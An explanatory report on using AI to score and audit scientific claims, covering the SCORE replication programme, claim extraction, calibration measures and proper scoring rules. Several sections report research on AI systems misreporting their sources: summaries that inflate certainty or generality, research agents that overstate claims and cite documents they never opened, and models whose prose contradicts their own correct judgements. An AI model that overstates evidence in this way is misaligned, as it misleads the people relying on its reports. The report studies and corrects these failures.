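# Using AI to score and audit scientific claims

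## What a confidence score on a scientific claim measures

A confidence score on a scientific claim is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the claim is to pass a stated test, usually a new study of the same question. Researchers have obtained these scores from expert panels, prediction markets, and AI systems that read papers. Scores are attractive because they are faster to produce than a repeat study. Scientists publish more than 10 million studies and other publications a year, according to The New York Times (2026), and repeating even one study takes time and money that most readers do not have.

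Suppose an education ministry official has a week to decide whether to fund a scheme that sends parents a weekly text message about their child's maths homework. The evidence is one published trial of 2,000 eleven-year-olds, in which pupils whose parents got the messages did better in the end-of-year maths test. Software reads the paper and returns a score of 0.60. The official could easily take that for a 60% chance that the scheme will work, but the software hasn't estimated that chance.

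### One claim, three tests

The score applies to one claim, meaning a specific, testable statement, and a paper usually makes several. The text-message paper might also report that boys gained more than girls and that more pupils handed in their homework. Its main finding could be solid and the one about boys a fluke. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) counted every claim in 200 social science papers and found 3,066, about 15 per paper. A single score for a whole paper would average over all its claims.

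Suppose the main claim has an effect size of 0.20. An effect size expresses how large a difference or relationship is on a scale that does not depend on the study's units. This one is a Cohen's d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual marks spread around the average.

Reproducibility is whether the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result. To check it, an analyst runs the calculation the paper describes on the trial's data and compares the result with the reported 0.20. If the result is 0.12, someone may have mistyped a number, or the paper may describe the calculation wrongly.

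Robustness means that other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result. The original team may have left out pupils who changed school during the year. Another competent analyst might keep them, or adjust for the previous year's marks. If the gain disappears under either choice, it depended on how the original team analysed the data.

Replicability is whether testing the same question on new data gives a similar result. To check it, a second team finds other schools, sends the messages and compares the marks.

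These definitions follow *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that works on research transparency. The center wrote them down because the literature mixes up the terms. Its own earlier "Reproducibility Projects" tested replicability, since they collected new data. For anyone buying a scoring system, how its makers got their outcomes therefore matters more than which term they used.

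### The SCORE programme

Most evidence on how social science claims fare on all three tests comes from one programme, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started it in 2019, and the main results appeared in April 2026. The US Department of Defense uses social and behavioural research to plan operations and guide investments, but had no quick way to tell which findings would hold up. Adam Russell, the programme manager who had the idea, told The New York Times that he pictured a kind of credit score for science that would identify findings fit to base policy on.

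DARPA's programme description, *SCORE*, called for automated tools that assign explainable confidence scores at least as reliable as the best human expert methods. The programme's own machine forecasts fell short of this, though later systems have come closer. *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence* (Alipourfard and colleagues, 2021) described a more modest use for the scores, guiding attention and resources towards claims that deserve further checking. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, similarly said in an interview with Brown (2026), published as *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science*, that replicability is only one part of whether a finding deserves trust, and that the programme chose it as a starting point.

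To check whether any score was accurate, the programme needed claims that people had actually tested. Its researchers chose 62 well-regarded journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, and randomly sampled 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018. They sampled within each journal and year so that no journal or period would dominate. Trained coders then picked a claim from each paper. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* that the claim had to appear in the abstract and be supported by a statistically significant test on human or social data. (A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.) The sample therefore contains no claims that something has no effect, and no qualitative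 research. A score based on SCORE's outcomes has not been shown to be accurate for either.

### What the human teams found

Missing data was the largest obstacle to checking reproducibility. From a random sample of 600 of the papers, Miske and colleagues could get the authors' data for only 144, and source data to rebuild the dataset for 38 more. Of the 143 papers they tested, about 54% reproduced precisely, with every statistic matching, and 74% reproduced at least approximately, which allowed effects to differ by up to 15% and p-values (the figures used to judge statistical significance) by up to 0.05. Success depended heavily on what the original authors had shared. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports approximate success rates of 91% where both data and code were available and 38% where analysts had to reconstruct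 the dataset from public sources. It is hard to know how much of the lower rate is due to errors in the papers and how much to the difficulty of retracing undocumented steps.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) tested robustness by taking one claim from each of 100 studies and having at least five analysts independently reanalyse the original data for each claim. The analysts used whatever method they thought best and reported one main result. Across 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed much less closely. Of the reanalyses that yielded a comparable effect size, only 34% came within 0.05 Cohen's d of the original, which for the text-message trial would mean between 0.15 and 0.25. Widening the band to 0.20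 raised the share to 57%, but for an original effect of 0.20, that band would count an estimate of zero as a match.

Lack of skill does not seem to explain the spread, since analysts who rated themselves as more expert did not agree with the original more often. Study design seemed to matter. Nearly half of the claims from experiments kept the support of every analyst, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. Aczel and colleagues had already excluded from the sample any studies whose data they could not get or whose published numbers they could not reproduce.

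Replication was the most expensive of the three. Tyner and colleagues started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, covering 274 claims. Which papers they replicated depended on feasibility, which could have raised or lowered the success rate. The designs were strong. Independent reviewers, joined by an original author where one agreed, criticised each plan in advance, and the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported. Even so, only 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant result with the same pattern. About 40% produced no significant effect, and about 10% produced a significant effect with a different pattern.

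The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the programme selected only positive results, and a finding that reached significance partly by luck will tend to look smaller the second time.

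The size of the effect may matter more to the official than the pass rate. A scheme that justifies its cost at an effect of 0.20 may waste money at 0.08, but a replication that found 0.08 could still be statistically significant and count as a success. A claim can therefore have a high replicability score even if the true benefit is much smaller than the paper reports.

### Base rates, and what 0.60 means

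The base rate is the share of claims in a set that pass the test. It is the sensible estimate for a forecaster who has not read the paper. If 49% of comparable papers replicate, a score of 0.60 means this one is somewhat more likely than average to replicate, and a system that returns 0.49 every time doesn't help its user distinguish stronger claims from weaker ones.

The base rate changes with the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen published criteria to their replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous criterion pools the old and new data and requires the combined result to still be significant, so the original result counts toward its own replication. The strictest requires the original estimate to fall inside the new study's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the new data, so it fails replications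 that come out much stronger as well as much weaker. The rate also depends on the unit of counting. It was 55% when each claim counted separately and 49% when all the claims from one paper counted together as one.

The reproduction rate also varies with the set of papers. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 articles from leading journals in those two fields and reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report results for 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. The full reproduction rate was 58.2% when teams started with the authors' final dataset and 28.4% when they started with the raw data.

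| Test that the score predicts | Set of papers | Share that passed | A score of 0.60 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| New study finds a significant result with the same pattern | SCORE replications (Tyner and colleagues) | 49.3% | somewhat above average |
| Old and new data, pooled, are still significant | SCORE replications (Tyner and colleagues) | 74.8% | below average |
| Original estimate lies within the new study's confidence interval | SCORE replications (Tyner and colleagues) | 28.6% | far above average |
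| Same analysis gives at least approximately the same numbers | SCORE papers with usable data (Miske and colleagues) | 73.5% | below average |
| Same analysis gives the published result | Leading economics and political science journals (Brodeur and colleagues) | over 85% | far below average |

In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) used a numerical study tailored to SCORE's data to test the criteria for replication success. At typical sample sizes, the criteria could not reliably determine whether a finding had replicated, because one original study and one replication often do not contain enough information. Some of the passes and failures used to judge a scoring system are therefore presumably wrong, and even a very good system will look worse than it is when judged against them.

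### Why one test cannot stand in for another

In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found little connection between how well a SCORE claim did on one test and how well it did on the others, so rerunning an analysis is a poor substitute for a new trial, even though it costs far less. The correlations between reproducibility, robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and a negative number means that claims strong on one test tended to be weak on the other. They caution that the correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because a claim's chances of entering the robustness study depended partly on whether it had reproduced. Other possible signs of credibility were no better as substitutes, with a median correlation of 0.08, ignoring sign.

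The pattern by field is similar. Education had the highest estimated replicability of the six disciplines, 63%, and the lowest reproducibility, 25%. Economics had the lowest replicability, 43%, and nearly the highest reproducibility, 70%. The replicability figures are too imprecise to rank the two fields (education's rests on 13 papers, with an interval from 32% to 86%), but the gap in reproducibility is much larger than the uncertainty. One plausible reason for that gap is that economics journals more often require authors to share data and code, which makes a paper's calculations easier to confirm but doesn't make an effect more likely to appear in a new group of people.

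A confidence score has to be reported with the test it predicts, because "Confidence: 0.60" can't be interpreted on its own. An official can use "an estimated 60% chance that a new, large study would find a statistically significant gain in the same direction," especially with the base rate printed beside it. The score also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the claims scored 0.60 pass the test.

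### What a replicability score leaves out

Even a well-labelled score does not establish whether the claim is true. Suppose the weekly messages contain practice questions that closely resemble the end-of-year test. A second trial with the same messages and test will show the same gain, but neither trial will have shown that the children are better at maths. Tyner and colleagues say of their own results that an original study and its replication can share a faulty measure or a hidden bias, and so produce a finding that is repeatable but misinterpreted. A failed replication does not refute a claim either, because the new study may have missed a real effect by chance or differed from the first in some way nobody noticed.

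Study quality is separate from replicability. The Center for Open Science lists validated methods, control of bias and the handling of competing interests among the things that credibility depends on. A careless survey could report that taller people weigh more, and that finding would still replicate. A careful experiment on an unlikely idea may be worth doing even though its claim deserves a low score. Ranking researchers by the replicability scores of their claims would therefore favor the careless survey over the careful experiment.

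Finally, a confidence score for a claim can be confused with a score for a citation. The official might write in the briefing note that text messages to parents raise exam grades at sixteen, and cite the trial. A careful reader could check the paper in minutes and find that it doesn't support that sentence, because the trial tested eleven-year-olds on one maths test. Software that checks citations may also return a number between 0 and 1. A 0.95 would mean that the paper very probably supports the sentence citing it, but the claim could still have a poor chance of replicating.

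### Scores, human audit and open records

Three safeguards can help someone in the official's position, and each has a gap that the others fill. Only scores can cover thousands of claims, but if the software misreads a claim, it will score the wrong statement with no outward sign of the error. A human audit can catch this, because a qualified person checks the software's judgement against the paper and other evidence and has the power to change it. Auditors can't check every claim, so they need scores to help them decide where to start.

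Both depend on open records, especially a provenance record, which traces a score back to the passages, data, model version and human decisions behind it. Without one, an auditor has to start from scratch, and nobody can later find out whether a bad score came from the paper, the software or a person. Records do little good unless somebody examines them. The Center for Open Science's *SCORE* pages link to the programme's data and code and to a searchable registry of hundreds of its individual studies, and they give an address for reporting errors. López-Nicolás reanalysed SCORE's results pair by pair and concluded that the true effect sizes were probably much closer to the replications' findings than to those in the original papers.

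## Extracting the claim from the paper accurately

Before scoring a claim, current systems use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find the claim in the paper and restate it so that it makes sense on its own. The model adds who took part, what the researchers did or measured, what they compared it with, and how large the effect was. It also links the claim to the sentence, table or figure that reports the result.

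### From the abstract to the statistic

Papers usually state a finding several times in different words. The abstract has a plain version, the introduction often has a hypothesis, and the results section has the numbers. SCORE's coders linked the three by hand. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer, 2026) tested whether four language models could reproduce those links in 2,257 papers averaging 367 sentences each.

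The models found the hypothesis more reliably when the researchers gave them a few likely paragraphs instead of the whole paper. Statistics were much harder to extract. Even when given the right paragraph, the models reached an F1 score of only 0.47 to 0.55. (F1 is 1 when a system finds every correct item and adds no wrong ones.) The researchers had removed tables and figures, so the test did not cover results that appear only there.

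*PaperTrail* (2026), which describes an interface for tracing AI answers back to papers, reports that no gold-standard benchmark exists for measuring whether a system finds all of a paper's claims. A vendor who promises complete extraction therefore has little evidence for it. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a project on how far papers exaggerate their evidence, had several models vote on which sentences in abstracts and introductions state the authors' own findings, and collected 10,641. Dropping any one model barely changed the result, but models can agree and still be wrong.

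### What a claim record should contain

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) was a public competition in which ten teams built software to score 132 claims. It supplied a short record for each claim. The table below shows one of its published examples and some fields a builder would want to add.

| Field | Entry | In the competition's format? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim text | Young people with higher fertility expectations were less likely to enrol at a four-year college (B = −0.11, standard error 0.03, p < .01) | Yes |
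| Effect value and type | 0.89, relative risk ratio | Yes |
| p-value, type and tails | .0002, exact, two-tailed | Yes |
| Population | Respondents aged 15 and over in 1997 | Only inside the claim text |
| Location | Results table, column "Without College Expectation" | Only inside the claim text |
| Design | Survey, with no intervention | No |
| Sample size | To be copied from the paper | No |

A relative risk ratio below 1 means the outcome became less likely. Here each one-unit rise in the expectation of having children went with a roughly 11% lower relative chance of enrolling, though the record does not define the unit. The paper gave only "p < .01", but the exact figure can be calculated from the other numbers. Dividing −0.11 by its standard error of 0.03 gives about −3.7, and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about twice in 10,000 tries.

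Sample size can sometimes be recovered too. Another of the competition's examples, about feeling pressed for time, reports its test as F(3,119). The first number is the number of groups minus one, and the second is the number of people minus the number of groups, so there were four groups and 123 people. Sample size can't be worked out this way from the college record, which is a good reason to give sample size its own field.

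### How a careless restatement misdirects the score

Suppose the software shortens the college claim to "Expecting to have children keeps young people out of college." This version drops the 1997 population and the limit to four-year colleges. Worse, it presents an association as a cause. The column heading, "Without College Expectation", suggests that this analysis did not control for whether respondents already expected to go to college. Teenagers who never planned on college might both expect to have children and not enrol, without one causing the other.

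Suppose the system returns a score of 0.80. That could be a sound estimate for the original claim, because the association could appear in every new survey even if expectations had no effect on enrolment. But an official who sees only the shortened sentence will read the 0.80 as support for a programme to change teenagers' expectations. Neither the original study nor a replication would have tested such a programme.

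Language models can overstate a paper's findings when they summarize it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give the example of a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. In the abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, but in ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk.

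### How accurately current models read papers

The newest models are very good at checking a stated claim against a table or figure. The organisers of SciClaimEval, a 2026 competition, paired claims from machine learning, language processing and biomedicine with the original table or figure and with a slightly altered copy. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *SciTrue*) entered systems built on models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These systems judged both versions correctly for up to 98.4% of pairs in the blind test.

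The competition was easier than real use in one way. The team knew that only one version in each pair supported the claim, so its software could compare the two and pick the one that fitted better. On the practice data, using that knowledge raised accuracy from 72.2% to 93.5%. Someone checking a single paper has no altered copy to compare it with.

Pulling numbers out of a whole paper is harder. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven models on measurements of how tightly calcium binds to other molecules. The best three averaged 92.6% accuracy and the other four 86.4%, but the average on one difficult paper from 1997 was 75.5%. The hardest papers reported the same quantity by two methods, or gave one value in the text and contradictory ones in the tables. Two were scans in which text-recognition software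 had corrupted the exponents. *LitXBench* (2026), a test that uses papers on alloys, found that models also overlook information that a paper provides only indirectly.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models from 2025 with a panel of specialists on judgements that go beyond copying. Both groups answered the same questionnaire about 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. GPT-5 agreed with the specialists about as well as they agreed with one another. The models rarely invented content. They were weakest at appraising methods and spotting contradictions within a paper, and the two Gemini models too often concluded that a paper had met a criterion for causation.

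### Right judgements that the write-up obscures

A model can also reach the right judgement and then fail to report it. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) showed this by asking models whether anyone had already studied a research question, which researchers often ask chatbots. The 40 questions came from papers newly accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling. The papers appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. Peer reviewers had accepted the work as new, so the correct answer was always no.

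Each model answered each question twice, in separate sessions but from the same retrieved papers, once in ordinary prose and once with a forced YES or NO. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The rest mostly acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having mostly answered it. All six systems had a gap between their forced and ordinary answers.

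| System | Judged the question unstudied (forced choice) | Stated this plainly (ordinary answer) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |

A model that always answered NO would score 100% on these 40 questions, so the first column is weak evidence by itself. Zyskind also ran sets that mixed studied and open questions, and the forced judgements on those were 89% to 99% accurate. The reporting problem occurred mostly on open questions. When the answering paper was available, ordinary answers plainly acknowledged the earlier study 88% to 100% of the time.

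The models also overstated what their cited papers showed. On the 40 questions, they made 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. Across 22 models given identical papers, the more capable ones judged the papers more accurately, but their reports differed more from their judgements.

Zyskind's correction separates the judgement from the write-up. A fixed template opens with the model's forced judgement, then uses a separate check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered. Astra's rate of plain reporting rose from 8% to 95%. Only asking for the judgement first helped much less. When all six systems read the same papers, it raised plain reporting from 52% to 63%, while the template raised it to 92%.

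The template repeats any mistake in the underlying judgement. Most of the questions were about machine learning, and AI models did the grading. Still, the method would be easy to apply to claim extraction. A model can fill in each field of the record separately, and ordinary software can then assemble the fields into a sentence, so the model has no chance to embellish it.

### Overstated summaries and unsupported citations

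Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion that went beyond the people studied, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The measure is strict, since changing a result from the past tense to the present counts as broadening it. The models are also now old.

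Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They asked five models, mostly small ones, to paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. These rates are rough estimates, because an AI model did the grading and human annotators agreed only weakly with one another about certainty.

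The errors can also build up. When Claude 4.5 Haiku paraphrased sentences from medical reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. A system that rewrites a claim at several stages should therefore go back to the original wording each time.

AI-written reports can overstate their sources even when they cite them. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined seven systems that search for sources and write reports with references. They took each report's main conclusions as its claims, gathered evidence for and against each claim from the cited documents, and had a model grade the overstatement from 1 to 5. On the largest question set, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 430 claims were materially overstated (a grade of 3 or more), as were just over half of Claude Opus 5.5's 445 and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's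 434. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator confirmed only 62% of the material overstatements in a sample of 73 claims.

The systems overstated claims partly because they opened few of the documents they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Giving them the full documents and instructing them to match their wording to the evidence cut the share of materially overstated claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither step worked nearly as well alone.

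Even the reference details need checking. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash produced fully correct reference entries only 46% to 54% of the time. Most errors were missing details rather than invented ones. Copying titles, authors and identifiers from a bibliographic database is safer than having a model write them.

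### How SciTrue and SciClaims attach sources

The competition team took its name from SciTrue, a web tool that Tan, Li and Gahegan (2026) describe in an earlier paper, also titled *SciTrue*. The user types in a claim, and the tool searches an index of over 214 million papers, writes a summary of the evidence and splits that summary into smaller claims. Beside each one it shows the relevant sentence, the full paragraph and the assumptions behind the finding, such as a small sample or a study in mice. It also labels the sentence's role in the source article, which is useful because a sentence from a background section may only repeat somebody else's result.

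Two annotators checked about 300 source attributions from each of three systems, covering 60 claims. The cited sentence, or an equivalent one, appeared in the source for 96.7% of SciTrue's attributions, compared with 74.8% for GPT-4o's search version and 81.0% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. Their scores for handling context and assumptions were 95.3%, 54.8% and 51.4%, respectively. The comparison makes SciTrue look somewhat better than it is, because SciTrue searches only academic literature, while fewer than half of the sources the other two cited were scientific articles. The evaluation also did not measure how many relevant papers SciTrue missed.

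*SciClaims* (Ortega and Gómez-Pérez, 2025) uses a small Llama 3 model to extract claims from a text the user supplies, refine their wording and compare them with 4.7 million biomedical abstracts. It labels each claim as supported or refuted, highlights the sentences it used to decide and gives a reason. On 120 documents, 76% of its claims passed all eight questions on a quality checklist, and the whole process produced a well-formed claim with the correct label about half the time.

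A larger AI model did that grading, no human checked it, and only one of the eight questions involved comparing the claim with its source. The developers had also written the checklist's criteria into the extraction prompt, so the 76% partly measures how well the software followed its instructions. In those instructions, they asked for "generalizable" claims, and their example of a good one was a sentence about neural networks outperforming decision trees, with no dataset or conditions.

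In a demonstration in the same paper, the source text says that cancer stem cells "are believed to contribute to" tumours and their spread, but the extracted claim is that they "play a key role". Another extracted claim, that these cells are more common in people with one type of breast cancer, came from a sentence about studies in cell lines and animals. SciClaims marked this second claim as supported, based on an abstract about normal cells that carry stem-cell markers. Its prediction score of 99.94% measures only the model's confidence in its own label.

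### Checks that catch extraction errors

The easiest check to run is exact-passage matching. The prompt published with *Can AI Validate Science?* (2025), a benchmark for linking claims to evidence, requires a verbatim quotation and a location for every claim and every piece of evidence. Ordinary software can then search the paper for each quotation and reject the record if the quotation is missing. This catches invented quotations, though a badly scanned paper will cause false alarms. It won't catch a genuine quotation attached to the wrong claim.

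A second extraction by a different model catches more errors. The second model reads the paper without seeing the first model's record, software compares the two records field by field, and a person reviews any disagreement. The best three models in the calcium test had an error rate of 7.4%. If two models with that error rate made unrelated mistakes, both would be wrong on about 0.5% of items (0.074 × 0.074). In practice, mistakes cluster in the same difficult papers, so the true figure will be higher.

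The last check is to give a model, in a fresh session, the restatement and its source passage, and ask whether the passage supports every part of the restatement, including the population and any causal wording. Zyskind's results suggest that this works well. When models were asked to check cited papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 120 of 138 overstatements they had made earlier and kept 230 of 245 correct claims.

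The wording of the check can sway the answer, so it helps to ask in more than one way. Wang, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification*, ask repeatedly whether a paper shows the claim to be true and whether it shows it to be false. One of their formulas combines the answers:

support = α × (share of "yes" answers to "is it true?") + (1 − α) × (share of "no" answers to "is it false?")

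The weight α sets how much the direct question counts. If α is 0.5 and a model answers "yes" to the direct question 90% of the time but "no" to the second question only 50% of the time, the score is 0.70. Using the direct question alone would give 0.90 and hide the inconsistency. The record should store the result as support from the passage, in a separate field from the claim's confidence score.

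## Producing a confidence score and calibrating it

Once a claim is in a standard record, a system can score it in five main ways. It can run a statistical model on features of the paper, ask a language model for a probability, ask the model repeatedly and count how often its answers agree, combine several models, or use a model trained on claims with known outcomes. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether the resulting scores are trustworthy.

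### Measuring a set of scores

The standard way to compare confidence scores with outcomes is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two, where a claim that replicated counts as 1 and one that failed counts as 0. For example, if software gives five claims a score of 0.8 and three replicate, and gives another five 0.4 and one replicates, its Brier score is 0.24.

- Among the claims scored 0.8, the three successes add (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the two failures add 0.8² = 0.64 each, for a total of 1.40.
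- Among the claims scored 0.4, the success adds 0.36 and the four failures add 0.16 each, for a total of 1.00.

Dividing the combined 2.40 by ten claims gives a Brier score of 0.24. That is a poor result. Four of the ten claims replicated, so someone who gave every claim the base rate of 0.4 would also have scored 0.24. Splitting the score into three parts shows what went wrong:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

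| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | How far each score is from the share of claims with that score that replicated | ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.4 − 0.2)² | 0.04 |
| Resolution | How far those shares are from the base rate | ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.4)² | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | How evenly the outcomes are mixed | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |

The software separated stronger claims from weaker ones, but both of its scores were 20 points too high, which cancelled the benefit. Lowering the scores to 0.6 and 0.2 removes the calibration error and reduces the Brier score to 0.20 without changing the ranking of the claims.

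A separate measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only how well the scores rank the claims. It is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that passed scores higher than a randomly chosen claim that failed, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten claims form 24 pairs of one that passed and one that failed. The claim that passed scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10, and scores lower in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71, both before and after the scores change.

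A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. If only 10% of the claims in a set replicate, assigning every claim a probability of 0.1 produces a Brier score of 0.09, so a vendor could advertise a very low score for software that can't tell one claim from another. For sets in which about half the claims replicate, the Center for Open Science wants automated systems to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research.

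### Statistical models that use features of the paper

The simplest models use only one feature. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) predict replication from the p-value alone. They first estimate how large the true effects in a field tend to be, relative to the precision of its studies. For any p-value, they then work out which true effects could have produced it and how likely each one is. The score is the average chance, across those effects, that a new study of the same size would find a significant result in the same direction.

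Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 10% to 25% chance of replicating, depending on the field. The chance is this low because luck has often helped such results reach significance. In experimental economics, the best of the three fields, the chance is 40% at a p-value of 0.01 and reaches 80% only below 0.00006. When Vu and Faridani compared their scores with actual replications, the scores had a lower average squared error than prediction markets, in which people bet on whether a study will replicate. They also found no statistically significant miscalibration, but they had few replications to test against.

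A model like this gives the same score to a careful trial and a careless one if their p-values match. Its scores will be too high if researchers tried several analyses and published the best one. The scores also apply to a new study with the original sample size. Past replication projects mostly used larger samples, which Vu and Faridani estimate raised success rates by 30% to 36%.

Other systems use many features. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, extracted 41 for each claim, including its statistics, its authors' characteristics, the journal and the funding. They trained their software on 402 replication outcomes, of which 252 were in psychology and only 5 in education, so a score for the text-message trial would depend mostly on how well psychology studies had replicated. Features such as the journal or the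 authors' records could also lower the score of a sound study by unknown researchers. More features do not guarantee better scores. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability*, reported that SCORE's own machine systems, some of them feature-based, failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

### Asking a language model for a probability

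Asking a model to write a confidence score is the easiest method to set up, since it needs only a prompt and the claim record. However, the model may not be right 70% of the time when it writes "0.70".

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked 15 models and human experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time and the experts about 20%. Everyone also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no more informative. The strongest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer current,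 and a five-point rating is cruder than a probability.

Errors in a model's confidence don't always run in the same direction. Language models tend to be overconfident about their answers to factual questions. But in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, and most of the answers were too low. A developer therefore can't correct the scores by always subtracting ten points.

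### Repeated sampling

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A system can ask the model ten times whether a claim will replicate and use the share of yeses as the score, or ask for a probability each time and take the average. Neither method needs known outcomes, but the extra runs cost money. Ten runs also give only a rough score. If a model would answer yes 70% of the time in the long run, a batch of ten will usually produce between five and nine yeses.

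More runs make the score steadier, but they only measure how consistent the model is, and a model can make the same mistake every time. Igoe and colleagues averaged four answers per question from Alibaba's open model Qwen3, and its Brier scores (0.297 with written reasoning and 0.334 without) were still worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Repetition is more informative if each run changes something that should not matter, such as the wording of the question or the order of the evidence. If the answers then vary a lot, the score is fragile.

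### Combining several models

Averaging the scores of different models can cancel some of their errors. If two models score a claim 0.9 and 0.5 and it replicates (counted as 1), their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average of the two scores is 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. The reduction of 0.04 equals the variance of the two scores, so averaging helps only to the extent that the models disagree. Adding models that share a bias does little to reduce the error.

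In an early test of this idea, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues combined twelve language models and compared them with 925 human forecasters on 31 questions from a forecasting tournament. In their summary of the research, Chakravorti and colleagues say that such groups of models can match or approach the accuracy of human crowds. But answering general forecasting questions is a different task from predicting replications.

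Chakravorti and colleagues combined software with people in a prediction market. Each software trader represented one past replication. If a new claim's features were similar enough to that study's, the trader bought "will replicate" or "will not replicate" contracts, matching the study's outcome. Human participants read the paper and traded with $25 each. The market's closing price became the score. On 30 SCORE claims, the mixed markets did at least as well as software alone in every field except marketing and education. With only five claims per field, those two exceptions could easily be due to chance.

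### Training a model to give honest probabilities

Developers can also train a model on questions with known outcomes and reward it for accurate probabilities. The reward has to be a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the highest reward on average only when the model reports its actual estimate.

The Brier score penalizes a model by the square of the gap between its reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. This makes the average penalty lowest when the model reports its best estimate. Suppose that estimate is a 60% chance of replicating. If the model reports 0.6, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Reporting 0.9 would raise the penalty to 0.33, and reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. Without the squaring, the average penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1, so training would teach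 the model to exaggerate.

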